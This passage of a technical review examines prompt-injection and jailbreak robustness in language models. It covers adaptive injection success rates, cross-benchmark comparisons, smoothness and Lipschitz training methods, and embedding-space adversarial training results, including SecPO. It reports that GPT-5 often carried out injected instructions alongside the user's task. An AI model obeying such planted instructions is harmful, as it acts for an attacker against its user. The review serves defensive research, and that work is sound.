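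Attackers can exploit cases where a change in wording changes the outcome. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents with the original injections, then with adaptive attacks that made up to 64 attempts per task, revising the injection in response to the agent. The original injections succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and the adaptive attacks in 30.66% to 95.41%. GPT-5.5 had the lowest success rate for the original injections, but its rate rose from 0.49% to 65.23% under adaptive attack. Sonnet 5's rate rose from 2.05% to 30.66%, the lowest adaptive rate of the seven. A comparison of models could therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether it used static or adaptive attacks. The revisions could change more than the phrasing, so the increases don't measure sensitivity to wording alone.

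### The nearest thing to a comparison across models

Combining two benchmarks allows a very rough comparison. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models access to a command line and 40 tasks, such as fixing code and managing files, and planted injections in the material the models would read. Three of these models also appear, at least by name, in Brittlebench.

| Model | Accuracy lost to padding (points) | Accuracy lost to word-level noise (points) | Injection ASR in INFUSE |
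|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.8 | 9.3 | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7.2 | 9.3 | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 9.4 | 22.0% |

GPT-5's accuracy was by far the steadiest under padding, yet it had the highest attack success rate (ASR). Word-level noise affected all three models almost equally, although their ASRs differed widely. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the two benchmarks may have used different model versions and settings. But GPT-5 is a counterexample to the idea that a model with steady accuracy must be hard to inject. Nguyen and colleagues report that it often treated injected instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's task, which it completed in 94.3% of attacked runs.

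The study with the most suitable design concerns jailbreaks. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, collected responses from 79 models and turned each response into a vector. They predicted each model's jailbreak attack success rate (ASR) from the ASRs of the models whose responses were most similar. This was more accurate than predicting the average ASR for every model, even when the prompts used to compare the models were harmless.

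So ordinary behaviour gives some information about vulnerability. But Helm and colleagues measured how similar models are to one another, not how much each model changes when its prompt is reworded. Two models could respond alike because both are steady or because both are erratic in the same way. One could adapt their method by replacing the similarity between models with a score for each model's sensitivity to rewording, and jailbreaks with injections.

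Ganiuly and Smaiyl report a correlation of −0.89 between two of their robustness scores, but they tested only four models. Both scores come from prompts that already contain an injection, so neither measures sensitivity to harmless rewording.

### What a proper study would have to control for

Model size and skill could distort the result in either direction. A model that follows instructions well probably copes better with unusual phrasing, but it may also follow injected instructions more readily, which would make models that vary less with wording look easier to inject. The developers of strong models may also train them more to resist injections, which would have the opposite effect.

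The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models resist prompt injection better. *Raccoon* (2024) found that models better at following instructions were more likely to reveal their hidden prompts to an attacker, while *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (2023) found that neither skill nor size was reliably related to robustness. In INFUSE, attack success rate correlated only weakly (−0.28) with scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), based on a public competition with 13 models, concluded that model family and training method mattered more for robustness than capability did.

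A study would also have to distinguish models that resist injections from models that fail to carry them out for other reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR in INFUSE, at 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness, because a spending limit had cut its runs short. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that some models avoided attacks embedded in raw web pages only because they failed to produce usable output. A study could count only the attacker goals that the model can achieve when the user asks for them, as the original SEP score does.

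Scoring adds another source of variation. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the models' responses to harmful requests the same and changed only the judge's prompt. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. A code-based check, like the one in AgentDojo, would avoid this problem.

The sample of models would need to be large. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two agent-safety scores and found a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which became +0.02 when the sample was expanded to 18. A quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Related models also provide less evidence than independent ones, since *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that reliable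 jailbreaks carry over more often between models built on the same base.

Using one benchmark for sensitivity to wording and one for prompt injection wouldn't be enough either. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) found that nearly half of all pairs of models switched order when the injection moved from a tool's output to its description.

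Even a clear correlation across models might not hold within any one of them. In INFUSE, models that took more steps to complete tasks when not under attack tended to have higher ASRs (a correlation of about 0.50), but within individual models the correlation was close to zero. Similarly, models that vary less with wording might resist injection better only because their developers also trained them against it. To find out whether lowering a model's sensitivity to wording lowers its ASR, researchers have to change the sensitivity and keep the rest of the training the same.

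## How can training make a model less sensitive to small changes?

Developers can make a model less sensitive to small input changes by penalising outputs that change sharply with the input, by limiting how much each layer can amplify differences between inputs, or by training the model to answer different wordings of a prompt in the same way. The experiments below measured accuracy and, in most cases, resistance to noise, rewording or altered images. They provide evidence about how much training can stabilise a model and how it affects accuracy, but not about whether it protects against prompt injection, because none of them measured how often injections succeed.

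### Penalising the slope

Smoothness penalties first became popular in language processing as a way to raise accuracy. A large model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples can fit them too closely, and a penalty on instability counteracts this. *SMART* (2020) searched for the small change $\delta$ to the embeddings that altered the model's prediction most, and penalised the difference it made:

$$R = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x + \delta),\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

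Here $D$ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. *FreeLB* (2020) searched for embedding changes that raised the loss, and trained the model to give the correct label despite them. Both methods raised scores on GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tests, so making a model smoother doesn't necessarily make it less accurate. Both methods predate the first descriptions of prompt injection.

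In 2025, Jukić and Šnajder's *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* penalised the rate at which a model's outputs change as its inputs change. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of these rates, where $J_{ij}$ is how fast output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. Their method, JacHess, lowers the matrix's Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm is at least the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input change, so lowering it far enough also limits how much any small change to the prompt can change the outputs.

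Computing the whole matrix is impractical. If each vector in a model has 4,096 numbers, the Jacobian of one output vector with respect to a 100-token prompt has about 1.7 billion entries. JacHess instead draws a random vector $v$ from a standard normal distribution, gets $v^\top J$ from a single backward pass through the network, and relies on the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_v \|v^\top J\|^2 = \|J\|_F^2$$

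Because the slope can change away from the prompt, JacHess also penalises the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly it does so. The full penalty is

$$R = \sum_k \lambda_k \Big( \|J^{(k)}\|_F + \sum_{d \in D_k} \|H_d^{(k)}\|_F \Big)$$

where $k$ runs over the layers and $D_k$ is a small random sample of the numbers in that layer's output. In its best-performing form, training alternates between ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples and lowering $R$ on 1,000 unlabelled ones.

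Rescaling the layers can lower this penalty too, without making the model less sensitive to small changes, so tests on altered inputs are more informative than the size of the penalty. Jukić and Šnajder fine-tuned each model to label sentences from GLUE, then replaced some of the tokens with a placeholder for an unknown word. The table gives average GLUE scores out of 100 and the points lost when they replaced 20% of the tokens.

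| Model | Clean score, ordinary training | Clean score, JacHess | Points lost, ordinary training | Points lost, JacHess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 | 78.3 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| OPT 125M | 69.4 | 73.9 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| OPT 6.7B | 84.4 | 87.0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.8 | 89.5 | 8.2 | 6.6 |

JacHess raised the clean score of every model but did not improve stability as consistently. OPT 6.7B's score fell exactly as much under corruption with the penalty as without it, so it did better on corrupted text only because its clean score was higher. Part of the accuracy gain may come from the additional unlabelled text. When Jukić and Šnajder applied the penalty to the training examples alone, Llama 2 scored 87.6, only 0.8 points above ordinary training.

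Other ways of penalising the slope did reduce accuracy. An older Jacobian penalty, applied only to the final outputs, lowered Llama 2's score to 85.2. JacHess gave the best results when it penalised the smoothest layers most, and the score fell to 81.9 when it instead penalised most the layers that were least smooth to begin with. Sampling 50 dimensions for the Hessian term instead of ten lowered the score by 1.5 points, which Jukić and Šnajder attribute to excessive smoothing. With 1,000 unlabelled examples, training took about 22% longer.

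These models only output a label or a similarity score, whereas a model that writes replies and calls tools can fail in many more ways. None of the altered inputs contained a competing instruction.

### A penalty on attention

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, concentrated on the attention layers. At each position, an attention head scores the positions it can see, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and uses these weights to average the vectors at those positions. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest weights, a very small change in the scores can move the weights by at most

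$$g_1(p) = p_1(1 - p_1 + p_2)$$

times its own size. This factor reaches its maximum of 0.5 when a head divides its attention equally between two positions. It is about 0.03 when one position has 98% of the weight and the next has 1%, and 0.01 when the head spreads its attention evenly over 100 positions.

The penalty, called JaSMin, takes the most sensitive position $i$ in each head $h$ of each layer $l$ and adds up the logarithms:

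$$R = \sum_{l,h} \max_i \log g_1\big(p_i^{l,h}\big)$$

It pushes each head either to concentrate its attention on one position or to spread it widely. A second version divides $g_1$ by the corresponding quantity for the $k$-th largest weight, which favours spreading attention over at least $k$ positions.

Yudin and colleagues tested JaSMin on transformers that classify images. The table gives the models' accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. PGD is an attack that uses the gradient to find pixel changes that make the model misclassify an image. AutoAttack is a stronger combination of attacks, and the researchers ran it with smaller pixel changes than PGD.

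| Training | Clean images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.05% | 13.11% | 2.10% |
| JaSMin, first version | 88.83% | 18.90% | 3.62% |
| JaSMin, second version ($k = 10$) | 91.08% | 15.47% | 2.45% |

The first version gave more protection than the second but lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. The second did not lower accuracy. AutoAttack still succeeded against both on more than 96% of images. On Imagenette, an easier dataset, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 6.86% to 10.62%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about one point.

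The second version doesn't carry over directly to language models, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first $k - 1$ tokens therefore have fewer than $k$ positions available, which makes the penalty infinite. The first version doesn't have this problem, but it can't distinguish a head that attends almost entirely to an injected instruction from one that attends almost entirely to the user's. The penalty is low for both because their attention weights barely respond to small changes.

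### Penalising only the directions an attack would use

A penalty on the whole Jacobian weakens the model's response to useful changes along with harmful ones. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization*, proposed a narrower penalty, AAJR, for agents that act in a shared environment. Each round of training would work as follows:

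1. Starting from the state $s$ that the agent observes, a search takes $K$ small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and stays within a fixed distance of $s$.
2. At each step, the program records the position reached, $s + \delta_t$, and the direction of steepest increase, $u_t$.
3. It measures how strongly the agent's action changes along that direction.
4. It adds the average of the squares to the loss.

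$$R = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \big\| J(s + \delta_t)\, u_t \big\|^2$$

Mumcu and Yilmaz proved that the best model whose sensitivity stays below a limit $\gamma$ along these directions is at least as good on undisturbed inputs as the best model whose sensitivity stays below $\gamma$ in all directions, because every model that meets the stricter condition also meets the weaker one. They also proved that if the limit holds along the whole path of the search, small enough steps keep the search from becoming unstable, a common problem in this kind of training.

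The paper reports no experiments, and its proofs don't show that the resulting agent is hard to attack. The first proof shows that the weaker condition admits more models by constructing one whose sensitivity is $\gamma$ along the directions the search takes and higher in the others. This model satisfies the condition, but an attacker who found a direction the search missed could still manipulate it.

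The theory also treats the disturbance as a shock to the environment, such as a sudden rise in other agents' demands, rather than as an injection. Mumcu and Yilmaz explicitly distinguish it from an adversarial prompt.

### Hard limits on the Lipschitz constant

A penalty discourages steep slopes at the prompts used in training. The margin argument requires ruling them out for every input, which a hard limit does. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with such limits in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*.

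A neural network consists largely of multiplications by weight matrices, and a matrix can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value. After each training step, Newhouse and colleagues shrink the singular values that are too large and leave the others almost unchanged. Computing exact singular values would take too long, so one of their methods applies two polynomials in turn, $x - \alpha x^3$ and then $x + \alpha x^3$. The two cubic terms nearly cancel for small singular values but not for large ones. With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, a singular value of 0.3 stays at 0.30, while 1.5 falls to 1.32.

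The guarantee also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Newhouse and colleagues used Muon, whose updates have a known maximum size, so they could choose $\alpha$ to cancel any growth. The more common AdamW has no such maximum. Newhouse and colleagues also modified the attention layers to give them a finite constant.

They calculated a limit for the whole model by multiplying the limits of successive parts, and adding them where the model sums two functions. Luo and colleagues prove this rule in their review.

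Newhouse and colleagues trained a transformer with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 10. It predicted the next token of web text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model of the same size. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, they had to relax the limits on the transformer's parts so far that the combined bound on its Lipschitz constant rose to $10^{264}$.

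A low limit costs accuracy because similar texts often need different continuations. Suppose two prompts are a distance $d$ apart, and the model should prefer answer A to answer B by $m_1$ nats on one and B to A by $m_2$ nats on the other. The gap between the two log probabilities then has to change by $m_1 + m_2$ over that distance, so

$$m_1 + m_2 \le L d$$

With $L = 0.3$ and $d = 4$, the margins can total at most 1.2 nats. If the model divides this equally between them, each correct answer is only about 1.8 times as likely as the wrong one.

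A bound of $10^{264}$, however, is too large to rule out any change in the output, whether from a typo or an injection. With a margin of 6 nats, the safe radius $m/L$ is $6 \times 10^{-264}$, far below the smallest positive number that the standard 32-bit format can store, which is about $10^{-45}$. Replacing even one token moves the embeddings much further than this radius.

The model's true constant may be smaller than this. It equals the product of the components' constants only if the direction each component stretches most is also the direction the next one stretches most. On one batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160 in the constrained model and 148,480 in the ordinary one. The constrained model therefore operates far from the worst case on normal text, but attackers look for abnormal text.

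Newhouse and colleagues tested resistance to attack on a small image classifier. A classifier with a bound of 15.2 and an ordinary one with a bound of 7,618.8 were both about 45% accurate on clean images, but the first kept more of its accuracy as the attack grew stronger. At that size and level of accuracy, the limit improved robustness with no visible loss of accuracy on clean images, whereas it made the 145-million-parameter language model less accurate.

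### Training on several wordings

Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning (PPCL), from 2024, compares the model's outputs on two wordings directly, so it can also cover paraphrases that lie far from the original prompt. Sadrieh tested a version of it whose loss, for a pair of wordings, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{JS}(\bar p_1, \bar p_2)$$

To calculate the penalty, the training program gives the model each wording in turn, followed by the correct response. It records the model's probabilities for the next token at every point in the response and averages them to get $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$. It then calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their midpoint $M$:

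$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Unlike the KL divergence, this measure is the same in both directions and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. With the invented probabilities for the budget email, it is about 0.0009 for the typo and 0.32 for the injected line.

A low penalty doesn't guarantee similar replies. During training, the model sees the correct response up to each token, but in use it continues from its own output, so an early difference can change the rest of the reply.

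Sadrieh compared PPCL with other training methods on two Llama and two Qwen models. He trained each model on 48 datasets, with several human-written prompt templates for each, and tested it on 11 datasets of kinds not used in training. Replies were scored by their overlap with a reference answer. Sensitivity was the variance of that score across wordings of the same example, leaving out examples that the model failed under every wording.

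PPCL was the best method on every measure for Llama 3.1 8B, but on both Qwen models it was less accurate and more sensitive to wording than training with one template per dataset. Sadrieh's explanation is that the agreement between wordings didn't carry over to new tasks. On new examples of the training tasks, PPCL did better relative to the other methods, though simpler ones still beat it on most models. Any defence that relies on agreement between pairs of prompts could have the same problem, because attackers can make kinds of changes that didn't appear in training.

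A second method, CoIN, pulls together the model's internal vectors for different wordings of one example and pushes apart those for different examples. It was steadier than PPCL, but on every model a simpler method did at least as well. The simplest was to mix all the wordings into the training data in random order, with no penalty. On three of the four models, this was the most accurate way to schedule the wordings, scoring 1.4 to 2.6 points above the average of the single-template models, but it didn't reduce the variance.

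Sadrieh's own methods change how training combines the gradients from different wordings. For 57% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings gave gradients with opposite signs, which partly cancel when ordinary training averages them. Prompt-TIES first drops the smallest gradient entries. Then, for each weight, it finds which sign has the larger total and averages only the gradients with that sign. If three wordings give gradients of 3, 2 and −1 for a weight, the ordinary average is 1.3 and Prompt-TIES gives 2.5.

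Prompt-TIES and a variant that drops entries at random roughly halved the variance on the two small models. They reduced accuracy on Llama 3.2 1B but not on Qwen3 0.6B, where they were also the most accurate methods. The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, a technique that saves computing resources by adjusting only a small set of added weights. Sadrieh also inspected six examples on which the 1B model had been especially inconsistent. After Prompt-TIES training, the model gave the same answer to every wording of four examples, but one of those four answers was wrong.

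### Searching for the worst paraphrase

All of these methods need rewordings, and the ones a developer collects may not include the most damaging. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) looked for a substitute for these rewordings inside the model. For each of 100 queries, they measured the distance between the original and the worst of ten paraphrases in the middle layers of Llama 2 13B. Reply quality tended to fall more as this distance grew, although the correlation was only 0.36.

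Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), adds a vector $\delta$ to the model's internal vectors at one layer and treats the result as an artificial paraphrase. An inner loop keeps the model's weights fixed and makes $\delta$ as large as possible without changing the loss on the correct response by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\mathcal{L}(\delta) - \mathcal{L}(0)| \le \varepsilon$$

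The constraint is meant to preserve the meaning of the query, since a faithful paraphrase shouldn't make the correct response much less likely. An outer loop then keeps $\delta$ fixed and trains the weights so that the model gives the correct response despite it.

Fu and Barez used another model to judge each model's replies against GPT-4's. The table shows the percentage of wins for the original wording, for the worst and best wording of each query, and on average. The consistency penalty is an earlier method that, like PPCL, trains the model to respond similarly to paraphrases.

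| Model | Training | Original | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 15.06 | 1.44 | 15.39 | 47.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Consistency penalty | 10.78 | 3.09 | 11.64 | 37.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | LAP | 12.56 | 1.99 | 15.48 | 49.79 |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary | 7.85 | 0.01 | 12.62 | 43.62 |
| Mistral 7B | Consistency penalty | 8.68 | 1.00 | 10.50 | 42.85 |
| Mistral 7B | LAP | 11.05 | 1.59 | 14.05 | 41.93 |
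| Llama 2 13B | Ordinary | 12.47 | 0.04 | 13.24 | 37.03 |
| Llama 2 13B | Consistency penalty | 14.80 | 1.36 | 12.99 | 39.73 |
| Llama 2 13B | LAP | 13.31 | 4.01 | 14.08 | 37.08 |

LAP raised the worst-case win rate by 0.5 to 4 points. The largest gain comes from a test with only 40 queries, so it amounts to fewer than two queries. The results are also noisy. LAP's worst-case rate on Llama 3 8B was 1.99% in one set of tests and 4.98% in another, a difference several times larger than its gain over ordinary training.

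On Llama 3 8B, LAP widened the gap between the best and worst wording from 45.8 to 47.8 points and lowered the win rate on the original wording by 2.5 points. The consistency penalty narrowed the gap to 34.7 points, mostly by lowering the win rate on the best wording, and the average win rate fell by almost 4 points. LAP hardly changed general ability. The average score across six standard tests rose by 0.6 points for Llama 3 8B and fell by 0.4 for Mistral 7B.

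Fu and Barez adapted LAP from latent adversarial training, which other researchers use against jailbreaks, but the constraint they added to the inner loop makes LAP less suitable for defending against attacks. An internal change that led the model to obey a different instruction would normally make the correct response much less likely. The constraint would then exclude that change, so the model would get little practice in resisting it.

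## Does adversarial training on embeddings reduce prompt injection?

Adversarial training on embeddings can make a model much harder to jailbreak, but the only controlled test on prompt injection showed no advantage over ordinary training on injected text. That test used static attacks, so it doesn't show whether the method helps against adaptive ones.

### The inner and outer loops

The method alternates between an inner and an outer loop, as Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing does. LAP's inner loop made the change as large as possible while keeping the loss on the correct response almost constant. Here the inner loop keeps the change small and makes that loss as large as possible, and the outer loop trains the model to give the right response anyway. In symbols, the developer solves

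$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta\big(E(x) + \delta,\ y\big) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $E(x)$ for the embeddings of the prompt and $y$ for the desired response. The change to the $i$-th token's embedding is $\delta_i$, and its length can't exceed the radius $\varepsilon$.

The inner loop takes a lot of compute if the change has to be text. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 has about $10^{102}$ possible values. Gradients give only a rough guide to which token to swap, so GCG has to run the model on many candidates. Embeddings vary continuously, so the search can take small steps in the direction of the gradient, and each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

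Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) used ten such steps in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. In their comparison, R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG strings, needed about 128 times as much computation for each adversarial example and 299 times as much for the whole training run.

They designed their method against jailbreaks. For each harmful request $x$, the inner loop finds the change $\delta^*$ that makes a particular harmful response $\hat y$ most likely. The outer loop then minimises

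$$-\log p(y \mid E(x)+\delta^*) + \log p(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta^*) - \log p(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The first term rewards a refusal $y$, which was the same short apology for every request, and the second penalises the harmful response. The third rewards normal answers $y_u$ to harmless prompts $x_u$, so that the model can't do well by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues call this continuous adversarial training, or CAT. Their variant CAPO drops the harmless prompts and instead penalises drift from the original model.

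The radius was 5% to 10% of the average length of a token's embedding. Two vectors of equal length at right angles are about 1.4 times that length apart, so the region around one token usually contains no other token, and the changed embeddings don't correspond to anything an attacker could type. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) adds that such changes require full access to the model and don't transfer directly to other models. They can still do a lot of damage, because every token in the prompt shifts at once, each in the direction that most helps the attack.

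Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to vectors deeper in the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) changed the vectors at the fourth layer of Llama 2 7B. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) changed the embeddings and the vectors at three later layers, using 16 search steps.

### Results against jailbreaks

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Both CAT and CAPO made them much more resistant to GCG and to attacks that rewrite the request. Later tests suggest that the protection is uneven. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) compared several training methods on 40 harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates for GCG and for PAIR, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request in plain language. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which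 at least one of seven kinds of attack worked, including sending the request unchanged. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | No defence | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 12.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | Paraphrased requests | 55.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
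| Zephyr 7B | MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | No defence | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 7.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Paraphrased requests | 52.5% | 22.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |

On Llama 3 8B, CAT nearly stopped GCG, but PAIR succeeded on 28 of the 40 requests, up from 27 before training. Training on paraphrased requests did the opposite. This roughly fits the margin argument, since a small radius around the original request covers finely tuned changes but not a thorough rewrite.

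MixAT combines the two by paraphrasing about half the training requests and then letting the inner loop change the embeddings of the paraphrases, so the region it searches surrounds an actual attack. For jailbreaks, this corresponds to starting the margin argument from the injected email instead of the clean one. On Llama 3 8B, PAIR's success rate was 2.5% with this method, but 25.0% when Dékány and colleagues alternated between paraphrases and embedding changes instead of stacking them. The "any attack" figure rose from 25% to 52.5% when they prepared all the attacks in advance against the original model instead of attacking the model as it changed during training.

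Latent adversarial training gave inconsistent results in the same tests. A released Llama 3 8B model trained this way had an "any attack" rate of 40.0%, but the rate was 67.5% when Dékány and colleagues retrained the model with the public code.

Much of the protection came with more refusals of harmless requests. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* when they gave more weight to the training examples on which the model did worst. This weighting cut the average attack success rate from 44.12% to 20.63% for Mistral 7B trained with CAPO. For Llama 3 8B trained with CAT, one version reduced the rate to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless questions.

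### Why a larger radius might help

CAT trains on embeddings that match no text, so it isn't obvious why it should protect against attacks written as text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves a result about this for a much simpler model.

Their model is a linear transformer, which has a single attention layer without the usual conversion of scores into weights. It reads $N$ worked examples, each a list of numbers $x_i$ with the answer $y_i = w^\top x_i$, and has to predict the answer for a new list without knowing $w$. During training, an adversary moves the embedding of each example by up to $\varepsilon$. At test time, the adversary instead changes the numbers themselves, by up to $\rho$ in each of the last $M$ examples. Fu and Wang proved that the expected squared error under this attack is at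 most

$$O\!\left( \frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\, \sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4} \right) + O(1)$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A larger training radius $\varepsilon$ increases the denominator and so lowers the bound. In this setting, then, practice against changed embeddings can help against changed inputs.

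The theorem supports the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1, the radius of 0.05 that Fu and Wang used in their experiments raises the denominator from 1 to only 1.00000625. The $O(1)$ term doesn't shrink, and the singular values may change with the radius. The proof also assumes that the weights start from a particular point, that the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs, and that training solves an easier problem, minimising an upper bound on the real loss.

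Their formula for the trained model also implies that, for a fixed embedding matrix, a larger radius shrinks every prediction towards zero. This makes the model harder to manipulate but less useful.

The bound is smallest when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their spread to CAT:

$$R = \beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar\sigma)^2$$

They tested the resulting method, ER-CAT, on six models, and the table shows four of them. Utility is the share of ordinary instructions for which a judge model preferred the tested model's reply to an older OpenAI model's reply.

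| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | Utility, no defence | Utility, CAT | Utility, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |

ER-CAT preserved far more of Vicuna's utility than CAT did, but less of Llama 3.1's. The gains are hard to attribute to the penalty because Fu and Wang also weighted the adversarial loss at 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, and weaker adversarial training should preserve utility by itself. Varying $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1.0 on two models had no consistent effect.

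In these experiments, unlike those of Dékány and colleagues, CAT also worked well against PAIR, cutting the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 41.8% to 5.0%. So CAT can help a model resist rewritten requests in some set-ups, although here the model also became much worse at answering harmless requests.

### The test on prompt injection

While developing *SecPO*, Chen and colleagues looked for a cheap way to generate strong injections during training, and tried changing embeddings. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard form of preference training. The baseline used ordinary text injections. The continuous versions added ten trainable vectors to each injection, and handled each example as follows:

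1. The program sets the ten vectors to the embeddings of common words.
2. It adjusts them for five or ten steps to make the model more likely to obey the injection.
3. It updates the model's weights with DPO, so that the model prefers the response to the user's instruction.
4. It resets the vectors for the next example.

For the budget email, the vectors would sit in or next to the request to forward the invoice. The inner loop would tune them to make forwarding more likely, and the outer loop would teach the model to write the summary anyway. This trains the model for injection invariance, with some local smoothness around each injection. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) recommends disturbing only the prompt during latent training, because real attackers control prompts, not responses. Chen and colleagues disturbed only the attacker's part of the prompt.

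They tried three placements for the vectors: scattered through the injection, in a block between two sentences, and in a block at the end. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on SEP with static templates, along with four measures of utility. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, GSM8K consists of school-level maths problems, and AlpacaEval2 compares replies to general instructions with those of GPT-4o.

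| Training | SEP ASR | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | AlpacaEval2 | SEP utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% | 23.7% | 55.4% |
| Text injections only | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% | 24.0% | 55.9% |
| Scattered, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% | 18.3% | 60.7% |
| Scattered, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% | 17.2% | 57.0% |
| Between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% | 18.4% | 57.8% |
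| Between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% | 16.9% | 50.2% |
| At the end, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% | 19.6% | 54.8% |
| At the end, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% | 17.0% | 50.0% |

None of the six continuous versions had a lower ASR than the baseline. The two best came within 0.4 points of it, a gap of about 37 of the 9,160 test items that another training run might reverse. But both lost a lot of utility. With ten steps and the vectors between sentences, the MMLU-Pro score fell to 25.9%, from 46.7% with text injections, and the GSM8K score fell to 69.7%, from 84.4%.

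More search steps lowered both the attack success rate for every placement and every utility score in the table. The number of steps served as the radius because it limited how far the search could move each vector. At the learning rate Chen and colleagues used, ten steps change each number in a vector by at most about 0.005.

The lower AlpacaEval2 scores may not be specific to training on embeddings. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on text injections optimised during training, its AlpacaEval2 score also fell, to 19.4%. But that training left the MMLU-Pro score at 46.2%, so the large falls in MMLU-Pro seem to come from training on embeddings.

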